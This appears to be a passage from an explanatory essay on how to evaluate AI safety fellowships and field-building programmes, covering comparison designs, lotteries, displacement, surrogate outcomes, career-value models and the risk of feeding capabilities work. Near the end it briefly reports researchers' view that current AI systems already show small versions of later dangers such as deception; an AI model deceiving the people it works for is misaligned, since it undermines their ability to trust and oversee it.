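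A sensible main outcome is whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Counting from the decision instead of the end of the fellowship gives fellows and rejected applicants the same follow-up period. The evaluator has to decide in advance which borderline cases count. A PhD on alignment might count, but an extension of the fellowship, which can last a year at MATS, should not. Someone who doesn't know who got a place should then look everyone up online.

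A survey would probably miss too many of the rejected applicants. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) had this problem in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, a study of Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives new companies cash and office space. Only 9% of applicants answered their survey, whereas 72% of participants answered one that the programme ran. They also searched Facebook, LinkedIn and a business database for every applicant, because most of the companies weren't in standard business records and the programme kept no performance data on those that didn't take part.

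The programme should publish which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data before anyone links applicants' scores to their careers, to prevent selective reporting. It also needs consent or another legal basis for using applications in research, so it would help to add a consent tick-box to the application form now.

### Matched comparison

In the example, 78 of the 120 fellows (65%) work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 208 of the 2,080 rejected applicants (10%). The gap of 55 percentage points is a nearly useless estimate of the fellowship's effect, because most rejected applicants were much weaker candidates.

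In a matched comparison, the evaluator pairs each fellow with a rejected applicant who has a similar education, publication record and history of work on AI safety. If 48 of the 120 matched applicants (40%) work in the field, the estimated effect falls to 25 percentage points.

Matching assumes that the evaluator has matched people on everything that affects both admission and later careers. This is unlikely to be true of a selective fellowship. If a mentor chose one of two applicants with identical CVs, the mentor probably noticed something that the CVs didn't show, such as a better research idea. Matching will then usually exaggerate the fellowship's effect. As a partial check, the evaluator can leave one achievement from before the application, such as a prize, out of the matching and see whether fellows and their matches differ on it. If they do, they probably differ in other ways too.

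### Difference-in-differences

The evaluator can also measure both groups before and after the programme and compare the changes, as Clemens and Demombynes did for the Millennium Villages. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

People tend to apply for a fellowship when they are about to change career, and mentors look for applicants who are improving quickly, so fellows would probably have changed more than others even without the programme. Subtracting the starting difference also changes the estimate little when almost nobody worked in the field at the start. If 2% of fellows and 1% of their matches already worked full-time on AI safety when they applied, the estimate would fall only from 25 points to 24.

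Fodor and Tidmarsh used this design to evaluate a 2023 conference in Melbourne for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Both were on the organising committee. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees around the time of the conference and again six months later, and 78 people answered both times. At the start, attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had given less money to its causes.

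The only significant result was about donations. Non-attendees reported giving about A$1,260 less in the second survey than in the first, while attendees' giving barely changed, so the conference seemed to have led each attendee to give over A$1,300 more than they otherwise would have. Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't believe this. Both surveys asked about the previous six months, and some Australians make their yearly donation just before the tax year ends in June, so their gifts appeared only in the first survey.

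On the other measures, such as how often people volunteered or applied for jobs in the movement, the two groups changed by about the same amount. Fodor and Tidmarsh took this as evidence against large effects on most attendees. But a researcher who commented on the study calculated that it had only about a 23% chance of detecting a modest effect, equivalent to one attendee in five moving up a step on the study's scales. With about 200 people per group, it would have had an 80% chance.

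### Near-miss comparison

Selectors already produce a better comparison group when they rank applicants. The evaluator compares the careers of fellows who only just got in with those of applicants who only just missed out. This assumes that the two groups are alike on average, except that one was given places.

In the example, 36 of the 60 lowest-ranked fellows (60%) work in AI safety, compared with 30 of the 60 highest-ranked applicants who did not get a place (50%). The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −8 to 28.

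The choice of comparison group can greatly change a programme's apparent effect, as data on research grants show. Researchers analysed applications to 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America and found that 26% of early-career grant winners won a later grant, compared with 15% of rejected applicants. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the original gap seems to have come from differences between the two groups that existed before the first grant.

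A near-miss comparison can still go wrong if one group is more likely to drop out of the data. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared young scientists who narrowly won US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, which averaged $1.3 million over five years, with applicants who narrowly missed them. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the unsuccessful applicants' papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, against 13.3% of the winners'. This suggested that failure had made the unsuccessful applicants better scientists.

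But these figures covered only people who later applied for or received NIH money. The team estimated that a narrow loss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points. If weaker scientists were more likely to give up, the remaining losers would look better even if nobody had improved. For instance, if two groups of 100 each include 20 outstanding scientists, and only the second group loses 15 of its weaker scientists, the outstanding share is 20% in the first and 24% in the second.

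Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the losers still did better. The researchers with data on 14 programmes found the same pattern among people who applied again, but it disappeared when they counted all the original applicants. They concluded that losers with highly cited work were especially likely to try again. Removing weak winners can't fully correct for this if there aren't enough highly cited winners to match those losers. This difference in who applied again seems a more likely explanation than failure making scientists better.

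A fellowship study that measures the share of applicants working in AI safety can count everyone, including people who left the field. Measuring the quality of alumni's research would leave those people out, because they have no research to judge.

### Regression discontinuity

Even close to the cutoff, people above it have slightly better scores than those below it. To account for this with regression discontinuity, the evaluator plots the outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff, and measures the jump between the two lines at the cutoff.

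In the example, the average ranks of the two groups of 60 are 60 places apart. If the share in AI safety work rises by one percentage point for every 15 places higher in the ranking, the groups would differ by 4 points even without the fellowship. The fellowship's effect would then be about 6 points instead of 10.

The design assumes that without the programme the outcome would change smoothly at the cutoff. The assumption fails if staff can raise a favoured applicant's score above the cutoff. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee checked for this in Chile by looking for an unusually large number of companies just above the cutoff, and by testing whether companies on either side already differed before the programme, for instance in staff numbers. They found no excess of companies above the cutoff and only one notable difference, in money raised earlier, mostly from people such as family and friends.

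Three studies of this kind are useful precedents for fellowships.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied the closest equivalent to a research fellowship, using all applications for the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. Winning one led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. An ordinary statistical comparison gave much the same answer as regression discontinuity, so simpler methods aren't always badly biased.

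Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied Dutch grants of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of success to bring more success. Committees ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a fixed line. Of the applicants just above the line, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of those just below it. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, and 28% of them became full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

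Yet the grant had no visible effect on publications or citations, so it may have helped careers mainly by adding a line to recipients' CVs. A fellowship could help careers in the same way, and a study that counted only jobs would not detect this.

Part of the Dutch gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. If the winners had applied at the losers' rate but kept their own success rate per application, about 18% of them would have won one instead of 26%.

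Studies that compare winners with losers are harder to interpret because the gap includes any discouragement the losers suffered. That discouragement wouldn't occur without the programme, which in the example rejects 2,080 people. If rejection put off only one in a hundred of them from AI safety work, the field would lose about 21 people, while raising the share of the 120 fellows who do such work by 10 percentage points would add only 12. Applying could also draw people into the field by leading them to read about AI safety for the first time. Bol and colleagues recommend that grant agencies tell near misses how close they came, and a programme could test this inexpensive remedy by telling a random half of its own near misses.

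Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee measured the effects of a programme's parts separately. Start-Up Chile gave each company about $40,000 and office space, and admitted some to a "school" that offered monthly progress meetings, contacts and publicity. The researchers found no evidence that the money and space helped on their own. The school made companies more likely to raise further money and roughly doubled their average staff, from 0.9 to 1.8. Only 59 companies attended it, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and one of the researchers sat on the programme's advisory board. A fellowship could use the same approach to test whether mentoring helps more than a stipend and computing.

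The result for money and space is weaker than it looks. Companies ranked just above the cutoff were only about 17 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below it, because officials departed from the ranking and some companies declined. If taking part had raised a company's chance of survival by 20 points, survival would therefore have jumped by only about 3 points at the cutoff.

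MATS's procedure raises the same difficulty. A score decides which 600 applicants may approach mentors, but only about one in five of them gets an offer. Near the bottom of the 600 the chance may be one in twenty, so a 20-percentage-point effect of the fellowship would show up as a jump of one percentage point at the cutoff.

The mentors' rankings are more useful because they determine who gets a place. An evaluator could align them so that each mentor's last successful applicant is at +1 and the next person at −1, much as Bol and colleagues did with the Dutch committees. But a mentor with one place may see a big difference between their first and second choices. Some applicants are also on several lists, so the evaluator should count only people who received no offer from any mentor as near misses.

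### A lottery among comparable applicants

A programme with 120 places could award some of them by lottery. Mentors would fill 60 as usual. For each of the other 60, a mentor names two people they would gladly accept, and the programme picks one at random. The evaluator follows all 120 people in the draws for 18 months and compares winners with losers, even if some winners decline and some losers find another fellowship. Comparing people by whether they took part would bring back selection bias.

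The evaluator must later find nearly everyone, and no one must change the random assignments to please a mentor. Kidd objects to randomising partly because MATS's mentors are volunteers and won't work with people they don't want. Letting mentors name both candidates would meet that objection, but would not settle whether any loss of quality is acceptable when time may be short.

Some losers will join another programme, so the study measures the value of this fellowship compared with the alternatives. If all the winners attend and 30% of the losers do an equally good fellowship elsewhere, a 10-point gap between the two groups implies that doing a fellowship rather than none has an effect of about 14 points (10 divided by 0.7).

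One suggestion for making lotteries fairer is to give the losers a certificate showing that they qualified and lost only in the draw. Employers would then know that both groups had passed the same selection, so any remaining gap between the groups' careers would probably come from the mentoring, contacts and experience. A programme that used certificates in half of its draws could estimate how much of its effect comes from the credential.

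### How many people a study needs

If a study assigns places by lottery and about half of its participants end up in AI safety work, the smallest difference between the groups that it has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of people in each group. (The 2.8 is the square root of the 7.85 used earlier to compare countries with and without institutes.) With 60 people per group, this is 26 percentage points, so the study would probably miss a 10-point effect.

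Regression discontinuity needs more people than a randomised trial, because admission depends on the score and the evaluator has to separate their effects. The required sample is larger by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the score and getting a place. If scores are spread evenly around the cutoff, r² is 0.75 and the factor is 4. If they form a bell curve centred on the cutoff, the factor is about 2.75. This table uses 4, which doubles the smallest gap detectable with a given sample, and assumes that everyone above the cutoff attends and nobody below does.

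| People in each group | Gap a lottery can detect (points) | Gap regression discontinuity can detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 26 | 51 |
| 120 | 18 | 36 |
| 300 | 11 | 23 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 11 |

A programme can detect smaller effects without adding places by following more of the applicants who lose its lottery. If it draws 60 winners from 240 suitable people and follows them all, the smallest detectable gap between winners and losers falls from 26 percentage points to 21. Combining five rounds of a lottery, each with 60 winners and 60 losers, would lower it to 11. Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed a lottery for conferences in which half of about 60 borderline applicants would attend. That lottery could detect only gaps of about 36 points or more in a yes-or-no outcome such as changing jobs.

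Most programmes are too small to run a regression discontinuity study alone. Detecting an 11-point effect requires 1,200 people on each side of the cutoff, while LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the shortages in AI safety, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If half of them were close enough to a cutoff to be useful, one year's fellows across the whole field would supply roughly the 1,200 needed per side.

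Pooling has drawbacks. Scoring may vary between panels and from year to year, so the evaluator should use each applicant's distance in rank from the cutoff. The same person may be a near miss at one programme and a fellow at another. A pooled result is also an average, so it could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones. But it would give funders a rough estimate of the value of an additional place, which nobody has yet published.

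### The best fellows and the noisy scores

Some people who run these programmes think that near-miss studies compare the wrong people. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for training courses believes, on admittedly rough evidence, that the best three of 15 participants often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would not show how the programme affected those three.

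A study of borderline applicants can help funders decide whether to pay for 130 places instead of 120, but it can't show whether the fellowship should exist. The best applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. But if a top fellow's work is worth ten times as much as a borderline fellow's, and the fellowship raises the borderline fellow's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, it only needs to raise the top fellow's by 2 points to do as much good. Even a study with 200 people per group would be far too small to detect a 2-point effect.

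Programmes could learn more about their effect on strong applicants by randomising start dates. Half of the applicants mentors definitely want could join the summer round and half the next one. Until the second group starts, the evaluator can compare the two groups to see whether the fellowship gets people into jobs sooner, which Kidd describes as MATS's main aim. Some of those asked to wait would go elsewhere, so applicants would have to agree to the arrangement when they applied.

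Selectors' scores are also unreliable. One senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again on a ten-point scale. The average hardly changed, but many individual ratings changed by more than a point (the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37). The two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Noise of this kind does little harm to a near-miss study and may help it. If luck largely decides who lands just above the cutoff, the selectors have accidentally run something close to a lottery. Noise also puts some of the best people near the cutoff, where the study can observe them. The two objections therefore partly cancel out, because selectors who can identify the best people can't be giving very noisy scores. The evidence for noise here comes from one person's ratings, but a programme could check how noisy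 its own scores are by comparing those that different reviewers gave to the same application.

### Would the job have gone to someone as good?

Even a perfectly run lottery can make a fellowship look useful when the fellowship has added nobody to the field. Suppose 60 winners and 60 losers compete for 60 jobs, and that without the fellowship 30 from each group would have been hired. The fellowship helps five winners beat five losers to a job, so 35 winners and 25 losers are hired. The winners' hiring rate is 17 percentage points higher, but the total number of people hired is still 60.

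Economists call this displacement. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in France designed to measure it. The trial evaluated intensive job counselling for young graduates who had struggled to find stable work. The government paid private agencies up to €2,100 for each person they helped into a lasting job.

The team sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to each share of eligible jobseekers to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer. This let them compare people who were not offered counselling with similar people in places where nobody was. Any difference between these two groups would come from competing with neighbours who had help.

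J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* reports that after eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than neighbours without the offer. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in places with no counselling. The net gain for those offered counselling was therefore about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the most competitive labour markets, the neighbours' loss was 7.7 points. After a year, people offered counselling no longer had an advantage over their neighbours.

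In an ordinary trial, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success. The comparison with AI safety isn't exact, since the French scheme helped people search for jobs and a fellowship also tries to teach them. Fellows may also create jobs by starting organisations, as Hobbhahn did with Apollo Research. But a fellowship that mainly strengthens CVs resembles job counselling, and a field with few openings for junior researchers resembles the competitive French markets.

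Evaluators can't easily copy the French design, because fellows compete for jobs across borders. In slides about the trial, *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) point out that displacement in a very large labour market may be real but spread too thinly to see. The AI safety labour market is small, but much of it is a single international market, so there may be no unaffected market to compare with.

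Without such a trial, evaluators can estimate displacement job by job. If the fellowship in the example has an effect of 10 points, it puts 12 people into AI safety jobs who would not otherwise have had them. If equally good people would have filled nine of those jobs without the fellowship, and they leave the field because they didn't get them, the net gain is three people. At MATS's published rates, living allowances and computing for 120 fellows cost about $3.6 million, which is $300,000 for each changed career or $1.2 million for each person added to the field. These figures leave out the value of fellows' research during the programme and of filling jobs sooner.

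### Too few people, mentors or posts?

How much to discount a fellowship's effect for displacement depends on what limits AI safety's growth. If employers can't find enough able people, a fellowship that trains more of them adds to the field. If the limit is money for salaries, the fellowship mostly changes who gets hired.

Nobody has published a proper test of whether the field is short of junior researchers, but the available evidence suggests there is no general shortage. MATS had about 18 applicants for every place, although many may not have been good enough. It needs roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. Żurek likewise thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers. Kidd also reports that AI safety grantmakers are struggling to hire. These are informed judgements,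 not measurements, but Kidd has no obvious reason to play down the shortage that MATS exists to solve.

Employers could supply better evidence from their hiring records.

| Evidence from employers | If able people are scarce | If posts are scarce | If mentors and managers are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to fill a junior research job | Long, with repeated advertising | Short | Short, but few such jobs exist |
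| Quality of the runner-up | Much worse than the person hired | About as good | About as good |
| Main reason for not hiring more juniors | No suitable applicants | No money for salaries | Nobody to supervise them |
| Likely result of doubling fellowships | More people in the field | More competition for the same jobs | Less supervision for each fellow |

The runner-up is the most informative of these. When an organisation hires an alumnus of a fellowship, the evaluator can ask the hiring manager who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. If managers say in 30 of 40 cases that they would have hired the next person with little loss, displacement is about 75%. Managers may exaggerate the merits of the person they chose, so the evaluator should also look at the scores the panel gave the finalists before it made its choice.

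The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has come closest to this. It reported 15 placements in which an employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. This means the employer would not have hired the same person anyway, but it doesn't show how good the next candidate was.

An evaluator could also look up the runners-up 18 months later, using the same rules as for the fellows. If a runner-up soon found another AI safety job, the alumnus did not displace them from the field, though someone else may have missed out as a result.

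## How do you judge results that take years to appear?

The fellowship studies described so far count who works in AI safety 18 months after applying. Funders care more about whether those people do useful work over the following decade. An evaluator who can't wait that long can use an early result in place of the final one, predict the final one from several early results, or build a model of whole careers. A few research teams have waited for the final results, in one case for twenty years.

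### When the early measure misleads

A surrogate outcome is an early measure that stands in for a later result, as tumour size stands in for survival in a cancer trial. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out the condition a surrogate must meet. Once you know the surrogate, knowing whether someone had the treatment should tell you nothing more about the final result. In other words, the treatment must affect the final result only through the surrogate. Test scores would fail as a surrogate for adult earnings if small classes also taught children habits that employers value but tests don't measure.

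A heart trial shows how badly relying on a surrogate measure can go wrong. Doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began to test this in 1987. Its doctors first tried the drugs on candidates and kept those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved in these patients before they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo in the main trial.

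Journal Watch (1991) reported that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators had stopped giving both drugs in 1989. Non-fatal problems such as further heart attacks were equally common in the two groups, so these other early measures would have given no warning. The investigators then tested a third drug and, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, ended that trial early too because more of the patients taking it died.

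Extra heartbeats did predict death. But the drugs also affected the heart in some other way, which the investigators couldn't identify at the time, and that harm outweighed any benefit from suppressing the beats.

Published papers could mislead a funder of AI safety fellowships in the same way. Suppose that past fellows who published were twice as likely to be doing good research five years later as those who hadn't. A programme could produce more papers by steering fellows towards small, safe projects, but the fellows would get less practice at choosing hard problems, which may be what made the earlier ones good researchers. Job placements have a similar weakness. A fellowship that persuades a student to leave a PhD for a safety job can report a success at 18 months, but after ten years the student may be a weaker researcher than if they had stayed.

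A second problem arises even if the programme works entirely through the surrogate. Ambitious people may both publish more and stay in the field longer, so papers would predict staying without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such common causes leads to overestimates, and that in extreme cases the surrogate can improve while the final result gets worse.

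An early measure of success can improve while the long-term result gets worse. In a hypothetical fellowship of 100 people, 50 are committed to AI safety and 50 are undecided. Without pressure to publish, 25 of the committed fellows and 20 of the undecided ones publish. Pressure raises the first number to 45 but puts off some of the undecided, so only 15 of them publish. The total still rises by a third, from 45 to 60. Five years later, 45 of the committed fellows are still in the field, the same number as without the pressure, but only 14 of the undecided are, instead of 20, so the field has six fewer people.

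### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures, because one rarely captures everything a programme does. The paper tests this method on GAIN, a scheme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside county, which encouraged people to take any job they could find, compared 4,405 people in the scheme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. The records cover nine years.

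The scheme raised employment by 11.7 percentage points over the first eighteen months, but by an average of only 6.4 points over the nine years. Anyone who assumed the early gain would last would have estimated nearly twice the true effect. A fellowship could produce the same pattern if it mostly helps people get jobs earlier than they otherwise would have.

Athey and colleagues then hid Riverside's later records and tried to predict them. The method has three steps.

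1. In a different group of people, whose long-term results are known, work out how early results predict the final one. The team used 13,725 people from three other Californian counties, and predicted their employment over nine years from their background and their first eighteen months of work, earnings and welfare payments.
2. Apply that formula to everyone in the trial. This gives each person in Riverside a predicted nine-year employment rate, called the surrogate index.
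3. Compare the average index of those in the programme with the average of those outside it. The difference was 6.1 points, very close to the true 6.4.

The method assumes that the comparison in the trial is fair, that the early measures together meet Prentice's condition, and that the link between early and late results is the same in both groups of people.

The second assumption held up quite well in Riverside. Among people with the same record over the first eighteen months, being in the scheme made almost no further difference to employment. The third assumption failed a statistical test, because people in Riverside did slightly worse in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early record. The prediction was still accurate, perhaps because this difference was small.

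The success is a little less impressive than it looks. With nine months of data instead of eighteen, the index would have predicted a gain of only 4.2 points, and with three months only 1.1. The team could tell that eighteen months was enough because it already knew the actual long-term result. Early employment also counts towards nine-year employment, whereas a published paper is a different kind of thing from a useful career. And if Prentice's condition could fail by any amount, the data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

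When other researchers tried the method on nine long-running trials in development economics, it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably because the early measures missed some of what the programmes did. Its estimates had about half the margin of error of those based on the actual long-term results.

A fellowship could already use data on its older cohorts to predict the long-term effect of its current programme. Suppose that, among people who applied around 2020, those with an AI safety job after 18 months were 40 percentage points more likely to be working in the field five years later, and that having a publication added a further 10 points. If a lottery shows that today's fellowship raises the share of people with jobs by 10 points and the share with publications by 20, the predicted effect on the share working in the field after five years is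 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 6 points. This relies on the weak assumption that a job or a paper predicts a later career as well now as it did in 2020, when the field was far smaller. The evaluator could check the assumption after three years, when some of the predicted careers are visible.

### Following people for twenty years

The Kenyan deworming trial mentioned earlier has one of the longest follow-ups in development aid. The project treated children for intestinal worms in 75 schools but started later in 25 of them, so children in the other 50 had two to three more years of treatment. Researchers surveyed a sample of the children about 10, 15 and 20 years later.

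Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, traced about 84% of their sample. People who had received the extra treatment spent 14% more on consumption, earned 13% more an hour and were 9% more likely to live in a city. Because the pills are cheap, the team estimated the return to society at 37% a year. A later study by some of the same researchers, Walker, Huang and colleagues' *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, found that deaths before the age of five were 22% lower among the children of people who had received the extra treatment.

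The first part of the dispute over these results is whether mass deworming does much for children's health at all. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* recounts how one set of reviews found no average benefit while a larger pooled analysis of trials found a significant one. By 2019 the two sides had almost the same estimate of the extra weight gained by children in treated areas, 0.11 kg in one review and 0.13 kg in the other, but the first margin of error just included zero and the second just excluded it. Croke, Hamory and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on the Kenyan study, again found significant benefits in *Meta-analysis and public policy*.

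Deworming's effect on consumption narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and its effect on yearly earnings fell far short. A weight gain of a tenth of a kilogram also seems too small to explain a 14% rise in consumption. Either deworming worked partly through something else, such as school attendance, or luck inflated the result.

GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, thinks luck probably explains most of the long-term gain measured after deworming. It expected an effect of about 1%, based on deworming's known effects on health and schooling. The surveys together gave about 11%, and GiveWell settled on 1.4%, in effect using the early outcomes to check the late one. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* then argued that GiveWell had ignored a decline in the effect over time. The estimated gain in earnings was about 26% in the first of the three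 surveys, 7% in the second and 4% in the third.

Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, accepted part of the criticism and cut the estimated benefit by a further 10%. Cohen gave the decline only half weight because the surveys weren't fully comparable. A quarter of the sample was still in school at the first survey, and only the later surveys counted farm profits. Ten other studies of help in childhood gave little guidance because three suggested fading effects, two suggested growing effects and five were mixed.

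Fellows are easier to trace than Kenyan schoolchildren, but data from 75 schools still left room for a tenfold disagreement about the size of the effect, so one fellowship with 120 places a year won't settle how large its own effect is.

### Modelling whole careers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that does research and field-building, commissioned models that estimate the value of several programmes without waiting for long-term results. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average machine-learning ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them).

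The models estimate each participant's future with and without the programme, and count the difference. A person's QARYs are:

type of job × ability × the sum over future years of (time spent on research × relevance of the topic × productivity × chance of still being in AI × time discount)

The Center counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. It valued each research topic at 0, 1, 10 or 100 times as much as adversarial robustness. It also discounted the value of research by 20% for each year of delay.

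| Programme (2023 estimates) | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden triggers in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
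| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event ranks first because it cost about $15 per person and the model assumes that attendees, many of them professors, moved their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. That shift is too small for any survey to detect. If it lasted less than a day, the event would drop to the bottom of the table.

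The Center warned against treating the results as final, and said that most inputs were first guesses. The estimate for Atlas shows how much these guesses matter. It began at 130 QARYs, rose to 350 after the modellers allowed for the jobs that participants might get, and to 3,100 after they allowed for ability and choice of topic. It then fell to 43 once they discounted for time, lower productivity early in a career and people leaving AI. The model also ignored anything Atlas did outside technical safety research. The Center said that switching between two plausible views of which topics matter could change a programme's value a thousandfold.

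The choice between training students and paying scientists can depend on the discount rate. The Center argued for 20%, on the grounds that early researchers in a small field have an outsized influence on its direction, but thought 30% was also plausible. Others argue that the best safety research will require studying more advanced AI systems, in which case later work could be worth more than work done now.

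The Center's simplest example makes the effect easy to recompute. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, starting in two years and working for 58. So $1 million buys, on average, one scientist's career. At the $500,000 a year that the Center assumed for a scientist, the same money would pay two scientists for a year, starting now. If all of them do equally good work on the same topic, the results per $1 million are:

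| Yearly discount | Training students | Paying scientists now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Training comes out far ahead if time doesn't matter, but behind if the discount rate is above about 27%. The figure for training is the sum of (1 − d)ᵗ over years 2 to 60, where d is the discount rate. In the full models, the discount rate matters less when comparing programmes for people of similar ages, because their research would start at about the same time.

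The 2023 figures are now mainly useful as an example of the method, because the summer course had already closed by then and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. If AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, a human research year in the 2030s is worth less, so the discount rate should be higher.

Even large funders rely mostly on judgement. Asya, who works on field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, says the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 but has no rigorous method for comparing the value of field-building with that of research or policy work.

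The team's main evidence is a retrospective survey from 2023, which asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%.

Surveying people who are already in the field avoids the long wait, but it leaves out everyone who tried a programme and left. Eighty-two people named university groups, which would be an excellent result if the groups had reached 1,000 students and a modest one if they had reached 50,000. The survey is also slow to reflect the effects of new programmes. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, which was about two years old at the time.

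### When more people could mean more harm

All these methods assume that adding a person to AI safety is good, but some participants in safety programmes go on to work on AI capabilities, making the systems more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of 72 respondents reported working on capabilities, while 56 reported working on alignment. A MATS representative later said that about eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, based on records that track careers over time. The two ratios may differ because people in capabilities jobs are less likely to answer surveys, or because some alumni moved into those jobs later.

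Defenders of the programmes argue that each extra person counts for more in safety because the field is much smaller. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. This argument is good if what matters is the balance between the two groups, but weaker if the danger depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers would make it arrive sooner.

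The person speaking for MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, though a figure of 10 would also be reasonable. On either figure, a programme that produces eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher does far more good than harm. But the ratio should include only careers that the programme changed. The fellowship in the earlier example led 12 people into safety jobs. If it also led three people into capabilities jobs that they would not otherwise have taken, it would do net harm only if each of the three did more than four times as much harm as each of the 12 did good. If displacement cuts the 12 to three, the fellowship would do net harm if each capabilities researcher did more harm than each safety researcher did good.

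Critics also argue that, on a loose reading of the field's history, efforts to interest people in the dangers of AI helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now build some of the most powerful systems. Anyone who counts those companies as results of field-building may conclude that it has done more harm than good so far. Defenders usually reply that the same efforts also created the whole movement that worries about these dangers, and that without it the world would be less prepared for them. They add that AI now attracts so much money and talent that a training programme can hardly speed it up. Asya accepts that field-building can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas or giving influence to the wrong people, but thinks the benefits have been substantially larger.

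People may disagree even about the value of a job in AI safety. Much current research makes today's models more reliable. Some researchers fear that this helps companies sell and deploy AI sooner without solving the problem of controlling systems far more capable than people. Others think that today's systems already show small versions of the later dangers, such as deception, and that keeping each generation under control may be the only way to reach a lasting solution. Evaluators can't settle this by counting how many people took safety jobs, because the disagreement is about whether the work helps.

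Programmes can report careers in enough detail for each funder to apply its own values. Suppose a fellowship led 12 people into safety jobs, eight working on making today's models reliable and four on controlling much more capable ones, while three other fellows went into capabilities research. A funder who counts each safety researcher as +1 and each capabilities researcher as −1 gets a total of 9. A funder who also counts the control researchers as +1, but thinks that work on today's models does slight harm (−0.25 each) and that capabilities work does a lot (−3 each), gets −7. Neither funder can calculate its total if the fellowship publishes only that it led 12 people into AI safety jobs.

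## How do you trace the effect of one institute when nothing can be compared with it?

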